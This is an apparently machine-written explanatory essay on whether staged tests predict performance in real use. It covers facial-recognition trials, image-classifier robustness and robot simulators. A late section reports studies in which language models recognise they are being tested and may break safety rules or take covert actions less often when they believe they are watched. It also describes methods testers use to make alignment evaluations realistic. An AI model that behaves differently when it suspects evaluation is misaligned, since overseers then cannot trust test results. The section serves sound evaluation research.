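The three kinds of biometric test count errors differently. A technology test counts wrong comparisons between two samples. A scenario test counts wrong decisions at the end of an attempt, which may involve several pictures. An operational test has to rely largely on the decisions that people dispute.

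The gate's error rates can differ greatly from the software's, and nobody can work out one from the other without knowing why comparisons fail. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 4% of genuine comparisons, and the gate takes up to three pictures before it turns someone away. If the failures are independent, the gate turns away 0.04³ of employees, or about 0.006%. If every failure comes from glasses that reflect the lamp in all three pictures, it turns away 4%. Allowing three tries can also raise the chance of accepting an impostor from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000.

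The last part of the argument is that standard errors assume a random sample, but designers of a stored test set seldom draw at random and often remove blank or poor pictures on purpose. They also cannot treat the set as a sample of a larger one they might have collected, because finding 30,000 samples means going to different sources than finding 300. The usual confidence interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty about performance in real use, however many samples the test has. Wayman and colleagues want testers to estimate that uncertainty by informed judgment and to say that they have done so.

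Labelling errors also add uncertainty. NIST has estimated that about 1 in 1,000 labels in government databases is wrong. If 10 of 10,000 pairs labelled as the same person show two people, a perfect program will reject those 10, and its measured error rate will be 0.1%. A weaker program may accept some of the mislabelled pairs, especially if they show twins, and the test will count those mistakes as correct. In one fingerprint evaluation, NIST cut off its graphs at 0.1% for this reason.

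### The hand readers and the divided speech collection

Wayman and colleagues' most striking case comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. In 1991 Sandia tested a device that recognises people by the shape of their hands and found an equal error rate of 0.2%. In 1993 a nearly identical device had an equal error rate of 5% at the same threshold. When the manufacturer asked for an explanation, Sandia discovered that one participant had been experimenting with hand placement without telling anybody, and it withdrew the report.

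The case shows that one person's behavior can distort a test's results, but it doesn't show that hand readers are impossible to measure. To raise the false rejection rate from 0.2% to 5%, one participant must have made nearly 5% of all genuine attempts, even if the device rejected every one. That can happen in a small test but is very unlikely in one with thousands of people. Listing the results by participant would have exposed the problem, and the cluster bootstrap would have given a much wider interval than the simple formula.

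In 2000 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested a very similar device at the same threshold and found 0.7% false acceptances and 0.5% false rejections. Wayman and colleagues count this as another failure to reproduce a result, since the rates are two to four times those of 1991. But the two laboratories, testing in different countries nine years apart, got rates within half a percentage point of each other. Someone buying a reader for an office door could reasonably have relied on either test.

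About halfway through the recording of KING, a 1987 collection of speech, a minor change to the equipment altered the mix of frequencies. This split the collection in two and disrupted analyses for years before researchers understood it. Someone comparing early sessions with late ones could have mistaken the change for an effect of time on the voice. Playing the same recorded sentence through the equipment at every session would have revealed the change.

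Both cases support the demand for control and reporting, but they don't justify giving up sampling intervals. Wayman and colleagues call it an ill-posed question whether two programs differ significantly given the size of the test. A buyer can still ask whether the better program would probably stay ahead with other people recruited in the same way. If the answer is no, the buyer has no good reason to prefer it, whatever happens in use. An interval therefore gives a lower bound on the buyer's uncertainty.

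Testers also can't use the argument to predict *how much* results will differ between stored data and real use. For that, they need cases where people have measured both.

### Drawn masks and real ones

NIST's pandemic test with masks drawn on photographs was a technology test. In the same year, the US Department of Homeland Security ran a scenario test, its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, in which 582 volunteers walked up to cameras with and without real masks. The rally covered 60 combinations of camera system and matching algorithm.

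In the rally, the median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them, so the median failure rate rose from 7% to 23%, a factor of about three. The best results were 100% without masks and 96% with them. For NIST's median recent algorithm, a mask of the usual height had raised false rejections by a factor of about 20.

These factors can differ without contradicting each other, because a failure rate that starts at 7% can't rise fifteenfold without exceeding 100%. The rally's systems had to take their own pictures of live people, which adds failures even without masks.

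The best results agree more closely. In NIST's first report on masks, from July 2020, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and 5% with them. The best figures in the rally correspond to failure rates of 0% and 4%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the tests used different tasks and pictures, and drawn masks don't slip or fog glasses. Still, for the best systems, the crude staged change gave roughly the right loss in percentage points.

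### Recruits in a police crowd

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist* of photographs and alerts an officer if a similarity score reaches a threshold. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walk past unnoticed. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, got around this for two British police forces by adding people of known identity to the crowd. (He is one of the three authors of the 2010 argument.)

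In July and August 2022, 405 recruits walked past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most were extras from acting agencies and some were police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge after every pass, which gave about 4,000 passes by people whose identity was known. The recruits weren't on the police watchlist in use, so they didn't disturb the operation. Mansfield's team saved the video and later used the forces' software, NEC's NeoFace V4, to compare it against photographs of the recruits mixed with about 178,000 custody photographs.

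The study's design combines all three kinds of test, although the police science office titled its page on the study *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. The streets, crowds and cameras were those of a real operation. The recruits followed instructions, as in a scenario test, and the team replayed stored video, as in a technology test.

At the default threshold, the software recognised the recruits on 89% of their passes. To measure false alerts, the team ran the video again without the recruits' photographs in the watchlist. The recruits set off 12 false alerts in 4,000 passes, or 0.3%. Mansfield assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist. On that assumption, a watchlist of 10,000 would produce about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, or four to six a day in London crowds of 24,000 to 38,000 a day.

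The team took ordinary photographs of the recruits, including selfies and phone pictures, and searched for them in the same collection. The software ranked the right person first in every one of about 4,000 searches. The threshold explains very little of the difference from 89%. The live system needs a score of at least 0.60 and the photograph search has no minimum, but only 13 of the correct matches in the photograph searches scored below 0.653, so at least 99.7% would have passed the threshold. Nearly all of the 11-point loss must come from other differences, such as people moving, blocking one another from view or turning away. The photographs were also unusually good, because the photographer generally retook any that were blurred or showed the person with their eyes shut.

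The recognition rate ranged from 83% to 94% across the five deployments. It was 91% when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. All the under-18 cadets came on the busiest day, when the software recognised 77% of passes by people shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of passes by taller people. Mansfield concludes that shorter people were probably hidden behind others. That is plausible, but age, height and crowding changed together. Inviting the cadets on a quiet day as well would have made a crossed design and helped to separate their effects.

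Three features of the study make 89% an optimistic forecast:

- The recruits' watchlist photographs were taken within a day or two of the video, so the test leaves out ageing. Police watchlists may contain much older pictures.
- The recruits had instructions to walk through the camera's view and not to look down at their phones.
- The team adjusted the face detection settings after running the same video. In London, less strict settings helped to raise the overall rate from 85% to 89%. In Cardiff, where heat of 33 °C had put the original cameras out of action, new settings made up for a hastily installed replacement. A forecast should use settings chosen on other video.

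One feature may have had the opposite effect. The saved video had visible compression faults that a live picture wouldn't have.

### The same software maker, 89% and 51%

The recordings from 2022 have become a stored test set. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) has used them to test software from Cognitec, and another NPL report (2025) covers software from Idemia. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses the street video to test a product of the kind Essex Police use. NPL calls this a technology evaluation, although the video shows a real street.

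At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised the recruits on 89.3% of passes. The standard error, calculated from each person's recognition rate, was 0.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 87.5% to 91.1%.

Essex Police had also commissioned a field test from University of Cambridge researchers, who studied the force's use of Corsight's system between January and June 2025. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that, in one part of the study, 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

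A gap of almost 39 points is too large to be due to chance. Even if only half of the actors were on the watchlist, and each either always succeeded or always failed, the 95% interval for the Cambridge result would be about 10 points either way. As a forecast for Chelmsford, NPL's interval would have been badly wrong, as Wayman and colleagues would expect.

But the software, cameras, crowd and watchlist photographs may also have differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of moving from stored video to the street. Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study raised concerns about bias, and Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the force believes an update to the algorithm has corrected the problem. If the researchers kept the Chelmsford video, running the old and new versions on it would show how much of the gap comes from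 the software. Without that video, someone would have to repeat the test with actors walking past the vans.

The problem matters to buyers because they often choose a product with only results from stored data or tests done elsewhere. An equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists NIST and Homeland Security results from July 2022, which the supplier provided during procurement. The force got its own field results only later.

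### Rankings, failure conditions and lower bounds

Even if an error rate doesn't carry over from stored data to real use, a tester may hope that less exact findings do, such as which system is better, which conditions cause problems, or how low the error rate could be.

The case for relying on rankings from stored data is weak. FERET's rankings changed between galleries of similar pictures. Wayman and colleagues cite a NIST test of fingerprint software in which one program did better on the first of two government databases and another did better on the second. On NPL's street video, NEC's and Corsight's software are practically tied at 89%, with 12 and 7 false alerts respectively. Corsight's 7 came from only three people, so the difference is weak evidence of which is better, and NEC's software hasn't been tested under the conditions of the Cambridge test. A large lead on pictures similar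 to those in use is still a sensible reason to put a system on a shortlist.

Failure conditions seem to carry over better, at least when they have an obvious physical cause. Masks hide part of the face whether somebody draws them or wears them. But a setting that is hard for one system may not be hard for another. Here are the recognition rates of both programs on the same video and the same people:

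| Deployment, 2022 | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 90% | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 91% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 94% | 91% |

Corsight and NEC both did badly on 16 July, the most crowded day. On 7 July, Corsight had its worst result, while NEC did about as well as usual. Crowding is specific enough to test again elsewhere, unlike "Oxford Street in July", which is too vague to count as a condition.

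Differences between groups of people may also carry over from one study to another for one product. With Corsight's software, NPL's recognition rates were slightly higher for men than for women, and higher for Black recruits than for white ones (91% against 88%), but these differences could be due to chance. Computer Weekly reports that the Cambridge study found differences in the same directions, and that the one favoring Black participants was statistically significant. With NEC's software, by contrast, NPL's lowest rate was for Black women, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

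The evidence mostly supports treating the share of people missed in a technology test as a lower bound on the share missed in real use. NEC's software missed nobody in the photograph searches and 11% in the street video, and Corsight's missed far more people in Chelmsford than on NPL's video. But a technology test can also overstate the error in real use. Wrong labels can make a stored test look harder than it is, and a gate that allows a second try may turn away fewer people than the software's error rate suggests.

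For false alerts, the supposed bound can fail badly. NPL's forecast for Corsight at threshold 55 is 1 false alert in 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000, and 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. After Essex resumed its deployments in April 2026, Corsight announced that the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match (Biometric Update, *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*). The forecasts would give about 62 false alerts with the longer list and 6 with the shorter one. The reported result comes from the company that sells the system. The watchlist may also have been shorter than 1,800, the threshold may have been higher than 55, or some people may have been counted several times.

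Operational trials usually report correct and false alerts but not the people the system missed. Western Australia's five-month trial of NEC's newer NeoFace M40 scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*. That is 1 false alert per roughly 153,000 faces, and 97% of the alerts were correct. But readers can't tell from these figures whether the system caught nearly everyone on the watchlist or only half of them.

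British Transport Police used the same NEC algorithm in 18 deployments at London railway stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports more than 500,000 scanned faces and a single alert, which was false. That is fewer false alerts per face than in Western Australia. There may have been no correct alerts because nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or because the system missed those who did. Having recruits on a separate test watchlist walk past the cameras during these deployments could have shown which explanation was more likely.

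## Whether staged results predict accuracy under natural shifts

The biometric comparisons between stored data and real use each cover only one or two products. Researchers who study image classifiers have more evidence, because they can run hundreds of models on the same staged and found (or "natural") shifts. Their results show how well a staged test predicts accuracy on found data, and how well baseline accuracy alone predicts it.

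### Effective robustness

These researchers plot each model as a point, with its baseline accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising line, a tester can estimate a new model's accuracy under the shift from its baseline accuracy.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. They define *effective robustness* as a model's distance above it:

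effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(baseline accuracy)

Here β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the line gives for a baseline accuracy of x. The line is fit only to models trained without special methods for handling shifts.

Stretching both axes near 0% and 100% usually brings the points closer to a straight line. A common choice is the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with z(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction a of the area to its left. For example, z(a) is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 98%.

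Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give such a line for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that imitates it:

z(accuracy under shift) = 0.842 × z(baseline accuracy) − 0.216

For a baseline accuracy of 90%, z is 1.28, the formula gives 0.86, and converting back gives about 81%. Here are two hypothetical models from Taori and colleagues, compared with this line:

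| | Baseline | Under shift | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 75% | 69% | +6 points |
| Model Q | 90% | 76% | 81% | −5 points |

P has much higher effective robustness, but Q is more accurate in both conditions, so Q is still the better choice for a buyer. A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy in both conditions. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under shift that the method produces.

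### Little transfer across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The staged conditions included corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and *adversarial* changes, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead a model. The natural shifts included ObjectNet's unusually placed objects, neighbouring video frames, and ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's original test pictures.

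They then checked whether models with high effective robustness to the staged changes also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial changes. (A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

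Models that are more accurate on corrupted photographs may still be more accurate on ImageNetV2, because generally better models tend to do better on both. But a tester can already identify those models from their baseline scores, and the low correlation means that the staged test added little information beyond those scores.

There were exceptions. Models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames and 4.9 on another, but their relative robustness was negative on both. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, a model trained on heavily altered pictures had an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

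Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most other individual corruptions, but no single staged change predicted robustness consistently. Training on much larger datasets helped on several natural shifts, though only a little on ImageNetV2. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected.

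ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtle ways that come from how people selected the pictures. Robustness to noise or fog wouldn't obviously help a model handle those differences, so the result doesn't show that a test in staged fog fails to predict performance in natural fog.

### Why another study found much more transfer

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared staged changes with five natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, hand-drawn sketches, and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified). Across 21 models, the correlations were much higher.

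| Study | Staged changes | Found shifts | Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Image corruptions | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | 0.24 |
| Taori and colleagues | Adversarial changes | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | −0.05 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNet-C and the related ImageNet-P | Average of the five | Mostly the drop in accuracy | 0.65 to 0.70 |
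| Laugros and colleagues | Sets of 18 varied changes | Average of the five | Drop in accuracy | 0.75 |

On ImageNetV2 alone, the two existing collections reached 0.86 and 0.92. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference from 0.24. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that drops in accuracy are comparable only between models with similar baselines. They report checking this, but their models range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101. The two studies also used different models.

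Dünkel and colleagues tested classifiers on generated images with snow, fog or a cartoon style. Larger classifiers lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but this advantage disappeared once the team adjusted for the larger classifiers' higher baseline accuracy.

Laugros and colleagues also show how to choose a better set of staged changes. They sorted 40 changes into six categories, such as blurs, color distortions and changes of position, according to whether training on one change helped with another. Sets of six changes drawn from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with the found shifts, while sets with one change from each category had 0.72. Adding more changes per category raised this to 0.75, but putting too many in one category lowered it. The gains are modest, but testing one change from each category takes no more time than testing six changes that include three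 kinds of noise, so it is a better use of a tester's time.

They also cite an earlier finding that robustness to computer-generated blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur. Together with the results on masks, this suggests that staged tests predict best when the found shift contains the same physical change. The average result across many staged changes is a poor predictor of accuracy under found shifts in general.

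### Accuracy on the line

Baseline accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift very well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that the points lay close to a line for many shifts. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

| Baseline data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of the test set | 0.997 |
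| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

On shifts where the fit was close, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line, not above it.

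Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise in a simplified case with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. Then, for a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

z(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α / γ) × z(baseline accuracy)

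If the clouds move 30% closer together and keep their spread, the slope is 0.7, and a model with 95% baseline accuracy should get about 87.5% under the shift. The random movement has little effect because, with many dimensions, it is unlikely to point in the direction a particular classifier relies on. If the shift does affect exactly what the classifier relies on, the formula no longer applies.

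The linear relation between baseline accuracy and accuracy under shift also weakens for some simple staged changes. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied in the same patterns as the photographs. A tester therefore can't use the baseline score in place of a test with Gaussian noise, which is among the easiest changes to stage.

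The worst case was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in images of tissue from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

### When better baseline accuracy means worse accuracy under shift

A line can also slope downward. Suppose that in the label reader's training photographs, most Leeds labels are white and most Hull labels are yellow. Models that rely on color will do well at the baseline. If the depots then swap label stock, the models that rely on color most will send the most parcels to the wrong depot.

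Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such inverse relations in Camelyon17 and in four of five other datasets. For Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each of ten networks 100 times, with ten random starts and one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

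The falling pattern disappeared when all ten networks were plotted together and only the models trained for ten passes were kept. The points instead formed a vertical line, as in an earlier large study. Testers looking for inverse relations should therefore include models from different stages of training and plot each network separately.

Teney and colleagues describe five patterns:

| Pattern | Probable cause | Baseline accuracy as a guide for choosing a model |
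|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Good |
| Vertical line | Several features work at the baseline, but only some work under the shift | Useless among models with good baselines |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for every model | Useless |
| No clear pattern | As for the vertical line, with a harder training task | Poor |
| Falling line | A feature helps at the baseline and misleads under the shift | Misleading |

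Researchers have since looked for the conditions that produce each pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a simple classifier, wrong training labels combined with features irrelevant to the answer can cause large errors under shift. It also shows that, in real datasets with noisy labels, accuracy under shift can fall as accuracy on the original distribution rises.

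Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that baseline accuracy should not strongly predict scores on a test set meant to reveal whether models rely on misleading shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and the 2026 version of the paper reports that most leading test sets still show a strong linear relationship between baseline accuracy and score. By this argument, close fits like those in the table above partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to collect.

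A good fit for a whole test set can also hide failures in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which models with higher baseline accuracy did worse. Some subsets made up more than half of the test set. A tester who tries this should confirm the result on models that were not used in the search.

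Staged tests can predict accuracy under shift when baseline accuracy does not. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies models that learn to recognise a record's source, such as a particular hospital, because the source was correlated with the answer in training. The researchers varied the strength and direction of that correlation with a parameter, α, and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Over five training runs, baseline results didn't predict this worst-group accuracy, but it changed almost linearly with α. A tester could therefore measure it at a few staged values of α, fit a line, and estimate accuracy at the value that occurs in use. The tester would need to know that value, just as the warehouse forecast requires knowing how often each light level occurs.

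### A better baseline helps less with lighting

The slope of the line also differs between conditions. Vendrow and colleagues generated pictures with 23 different shifts and plotted the accuracy of a range of ImageNet classifiers under each one. Putting objects "in the water" and showing them in "studio lighting" reduced average accuracy by similar amounts, but an advantage in baseline accuracy carried over much more to the water pictures than to the studio-lighting ones. In general, changes of lighting had lower slopes than changes of background, and changes to object attributes such as color fell in between.

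A warehouse manager who replaces the label reader with a model that has better baseline accuracy might therefore see little improvement in unusual light. The result comes from generated photographs of everyday objects, so it may not hold for labels, but it is a good reason to test the effect of light directly.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A tester needs correct answers for the shifted data to draw the line, and these are often expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without these answers, using *agreement*, the share of inputs for which two models give the same answer.

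The tester needs several neural networks trained on the same data. For each pair, the tester measures how often the two networks agree on baseline data and on unlabelled shifted data, then fits a line to the results. When baseline accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, the line for agreement has almost the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The tester can then use the agreement line to estimate a model's accuracy under shift from its baseline accuracy.

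For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the published accuracy line gives 80.0% for a model with a baseline accuracy of 90%. The agreement line gives 80.9%, which is 0.9 percentage points too high. Where agreement follows a line, the method's average error was at most 2%.

For the wildlife cameras, the same calculation gives 81% from the accuracy line and 67% from the agreement line. But the agreement points are widely scattered, with an R² of 0.42, compared with 0.996 for fog. The tester can see this scatter without labels, and it is a reason not to rely on the estimate.

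This warning doesn't catch every failure. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), models trained on data with misleading shortcuts agreed more often than their accuracy would suggest, so estimating accuracy from agreement would give too high a figure. Models that have learned the same shortcut can make the same mistakes. For example, if the parcel company reassigns its routing codes, the old models may all still agree on the wrong depot.

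The lines for agreement and accuracy match only for neural networks, and a buyer with access to one commercial product has no second model to compare it with. Other label-free methods exist, but *ALSA* (2025) found that each rival method it compared was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset. Its own method had errors below 10% on all of them, though the paper acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate for every shift.

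### Simulated and real robots

Robot researchers face the same question when they test policies in simulation. They run several policies in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. Take three invented policies:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 50% |

The *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.93. The *Spearman correlation*, which compares only the rankings, is 0.5 because the simulator puts B and C in the wrong order.

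Neither measure shows how much this mistake matters, so researchers use the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, they take the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences over all policies. A has no violation, while B and C each have one of 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 3.3 points. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports MMRV alongside Pearson correlation because a close linear relation doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

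A constant error doesn't affect any of the three measures. In the example, the simulator's scores are on average 10 points too low, and lowering them all by another 10 wouldn't change the measures.

Recent simulators often rank policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026), in which a neural network generates what the robot's camera would see, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. The correlation rose with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

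Absolute success rates are less consistent. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, though the simulator preserved the comparison between policies. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than those on the real robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the most accurate recent result, with predicted success rates differing from real ones by 2.41 points on average over 90 matched sessions.

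High correlations can be misleading when there are few policies or when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, too few for stable rank correlations, so it pools 16 combinations of method and task. Suppose every method succeeds about 90% of the time on one task and 20% on another, in both simulation and reality. The pooled correlation would be high even if the simulator ranked the methods at random within each task. *H2RBench* therefore also reports the MMRV, which it calculates from comparisons within each task. *ODP-Bench* (2025) describes a similar problem with image classifiers, where a few models with very low accuracy can produce a high R² even when the ranking is poor.

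A simulator that is accurate in normal conditions may still get the effect of a shift wrong, as the driving simulator apparently did with rain. Someone who wants to stage darkness in simulation should therefore test several policies and compare how much darkness lowers their success rates in the simulator and on the real robot, rather than compare only their success rates in normal light.

### When a language model recognises the test

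Some language models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one, so the test is itself a condition that affects the results. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows safety rules when it could gain by breaking them. It matters less for the label reader, because being in a test doesn't help it read a dark label.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 5% of the others. If it classifies 80% of test conversations as tests, the tester will measure a violation rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. If it classifies 10% of real conversations as tests, the rate in use will be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%.

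The evidence is mixed on how strongly recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from real ones well above chance when asked. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

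Discarding the conversations in which a model mentions a test isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle this either, since a model that identifies the test when asked may not have noticed it while answering.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates two reasons a model may recognise that it is being tested. The environment may look artificial, for example because the files are too tidy, or the task may be suspicious because it involves a high-stakes situation in which nobody would normally use the model. To tell these apart, the institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, for ordinary work. Recreating one of these harmless tasks in the test environment gives something close to a matched pair. If the model recognises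 the copy as a test more often than the original, the environment is the likely reason.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) changes features of the test environment, such as whether someone oversees the model's actions or whether its goal conflicts with its instructions. It measures how each change affects the odds that a model mentions being in a test. This shows whether a staged condition also makes the test easier to recognise. If a model behaves better under oversight but is also more likely to suspect a test, the suspicion could explain some of the improvement.

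Other methods start from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several of them, which can serve as rough levels of realism:

1. A fully simulated conversation.
2. A simulation in which a filter scores each step for realism and asks for a revision if the score is too low.
3. A real record of the model at work, with a test request added at the end.
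4. The beginning of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, from which the model under test writes the next response.

With the last method, models recognised tests at rates close to those in real traffic. These levels of realism have no unit like lux, and their order is only approximate. The task also tends to change along with the environment from one level to the next, so a tester should keep the request the same wherever possible. If the rate of rule-breaking stays the same across levels, recognition probably isn't distorting the result much. If the rate rises with realism, the tester should base any forecast on the most realistic level, and even that rate may be too low.

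### Checking a staged test against a sample from use

The most direct way to check whether a staged test predicts performance in use is to label a small sample of real cases and compare the system's accuracy on them with the accuracy the test predicted. In the warehouse, the tester can do this for system A, using its accuracies in the light test as the predictions.

1. Write down the forecast for each light level before looking at the sample, along with the size of error that would change the decision.
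2. Record the light level with every photograph from the working belt for several weeks, then draw 100 at random from each level. A plain random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 at 50 lux, where problems are most likely. All 100 shouldn't come from one evening, because they might share a faulty printer or a dirty lens.
3. Have people determine the correct depot for each parcel without seeing the system's answer. They should check the parcel or the shipping record if the photograph is unreadable. Leaving out unreadable labels would remove the cases most likely to go wrong.
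4. Compare the results with the forecast at each level, as well as overall.

The results might look like this, with intervals from the Clopper-Pearson method, which is more reliable than the simple standard error when accuracy is near 100%:

| Light (lux) | Share of use | Forecast | Correct in sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 98% | 97 of 100 | 91–99% |
| 200 | 30% | 97% | 96 of 100 | 90–99% |
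| 100 | 15% | 96% | 94 of 100 | 87–98% |
| 50 | 5% | 93% | 78 of 100 | 69–86% |

The sample's accuracy, weighted by use, is 95.3%, plus or minus about 2 points, which is compatible with the forecast of 97.2%. At 50 lux, however, the forecast is 15 points too high, far more than chance would explain. A tester who checked only the overall figure would have missed this error and accepted the staged test. If the labels come in groups, the tester should use the cluster bootstrap before ruling out chance.

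5. Find the cause by staging the failed condition again with the real items. The tester takes the 100 parcels from the 50 lux sample and photographs them in the test rig at 50 lux on a slow belt. If the system now reads about 92, the labels are no harder than those in the original test, and something on the working belt, perhaps its speed, causes the loss. If it still reads about 78, the evening's labels are probably harder to read.
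6. Correct the forecast only where the sample supports a correction. Replacing 93% with 78% at 50 lux lowers the overall forecast from 97.2% to 96.4%. The differences at the other levels are too small to distinguish from chance, so the tester should leave those figures alone.
7. Check the corrected forecast on a new sample. The original 100 parcels can't confirm a figure that the tester took from them.

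A hundred parcels per level are enough to reveal a 15-point error but not a 2-point one. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 independent items per level, and to within 2 points takes nearly 900. The tester also can't use the sample to check light levels that didn't occur during collection. If the light in the warehouse never fell to 25 lux in those weeks, the staged result of 60% remains the only evidence of how accurate the system would be if the lamps failed.
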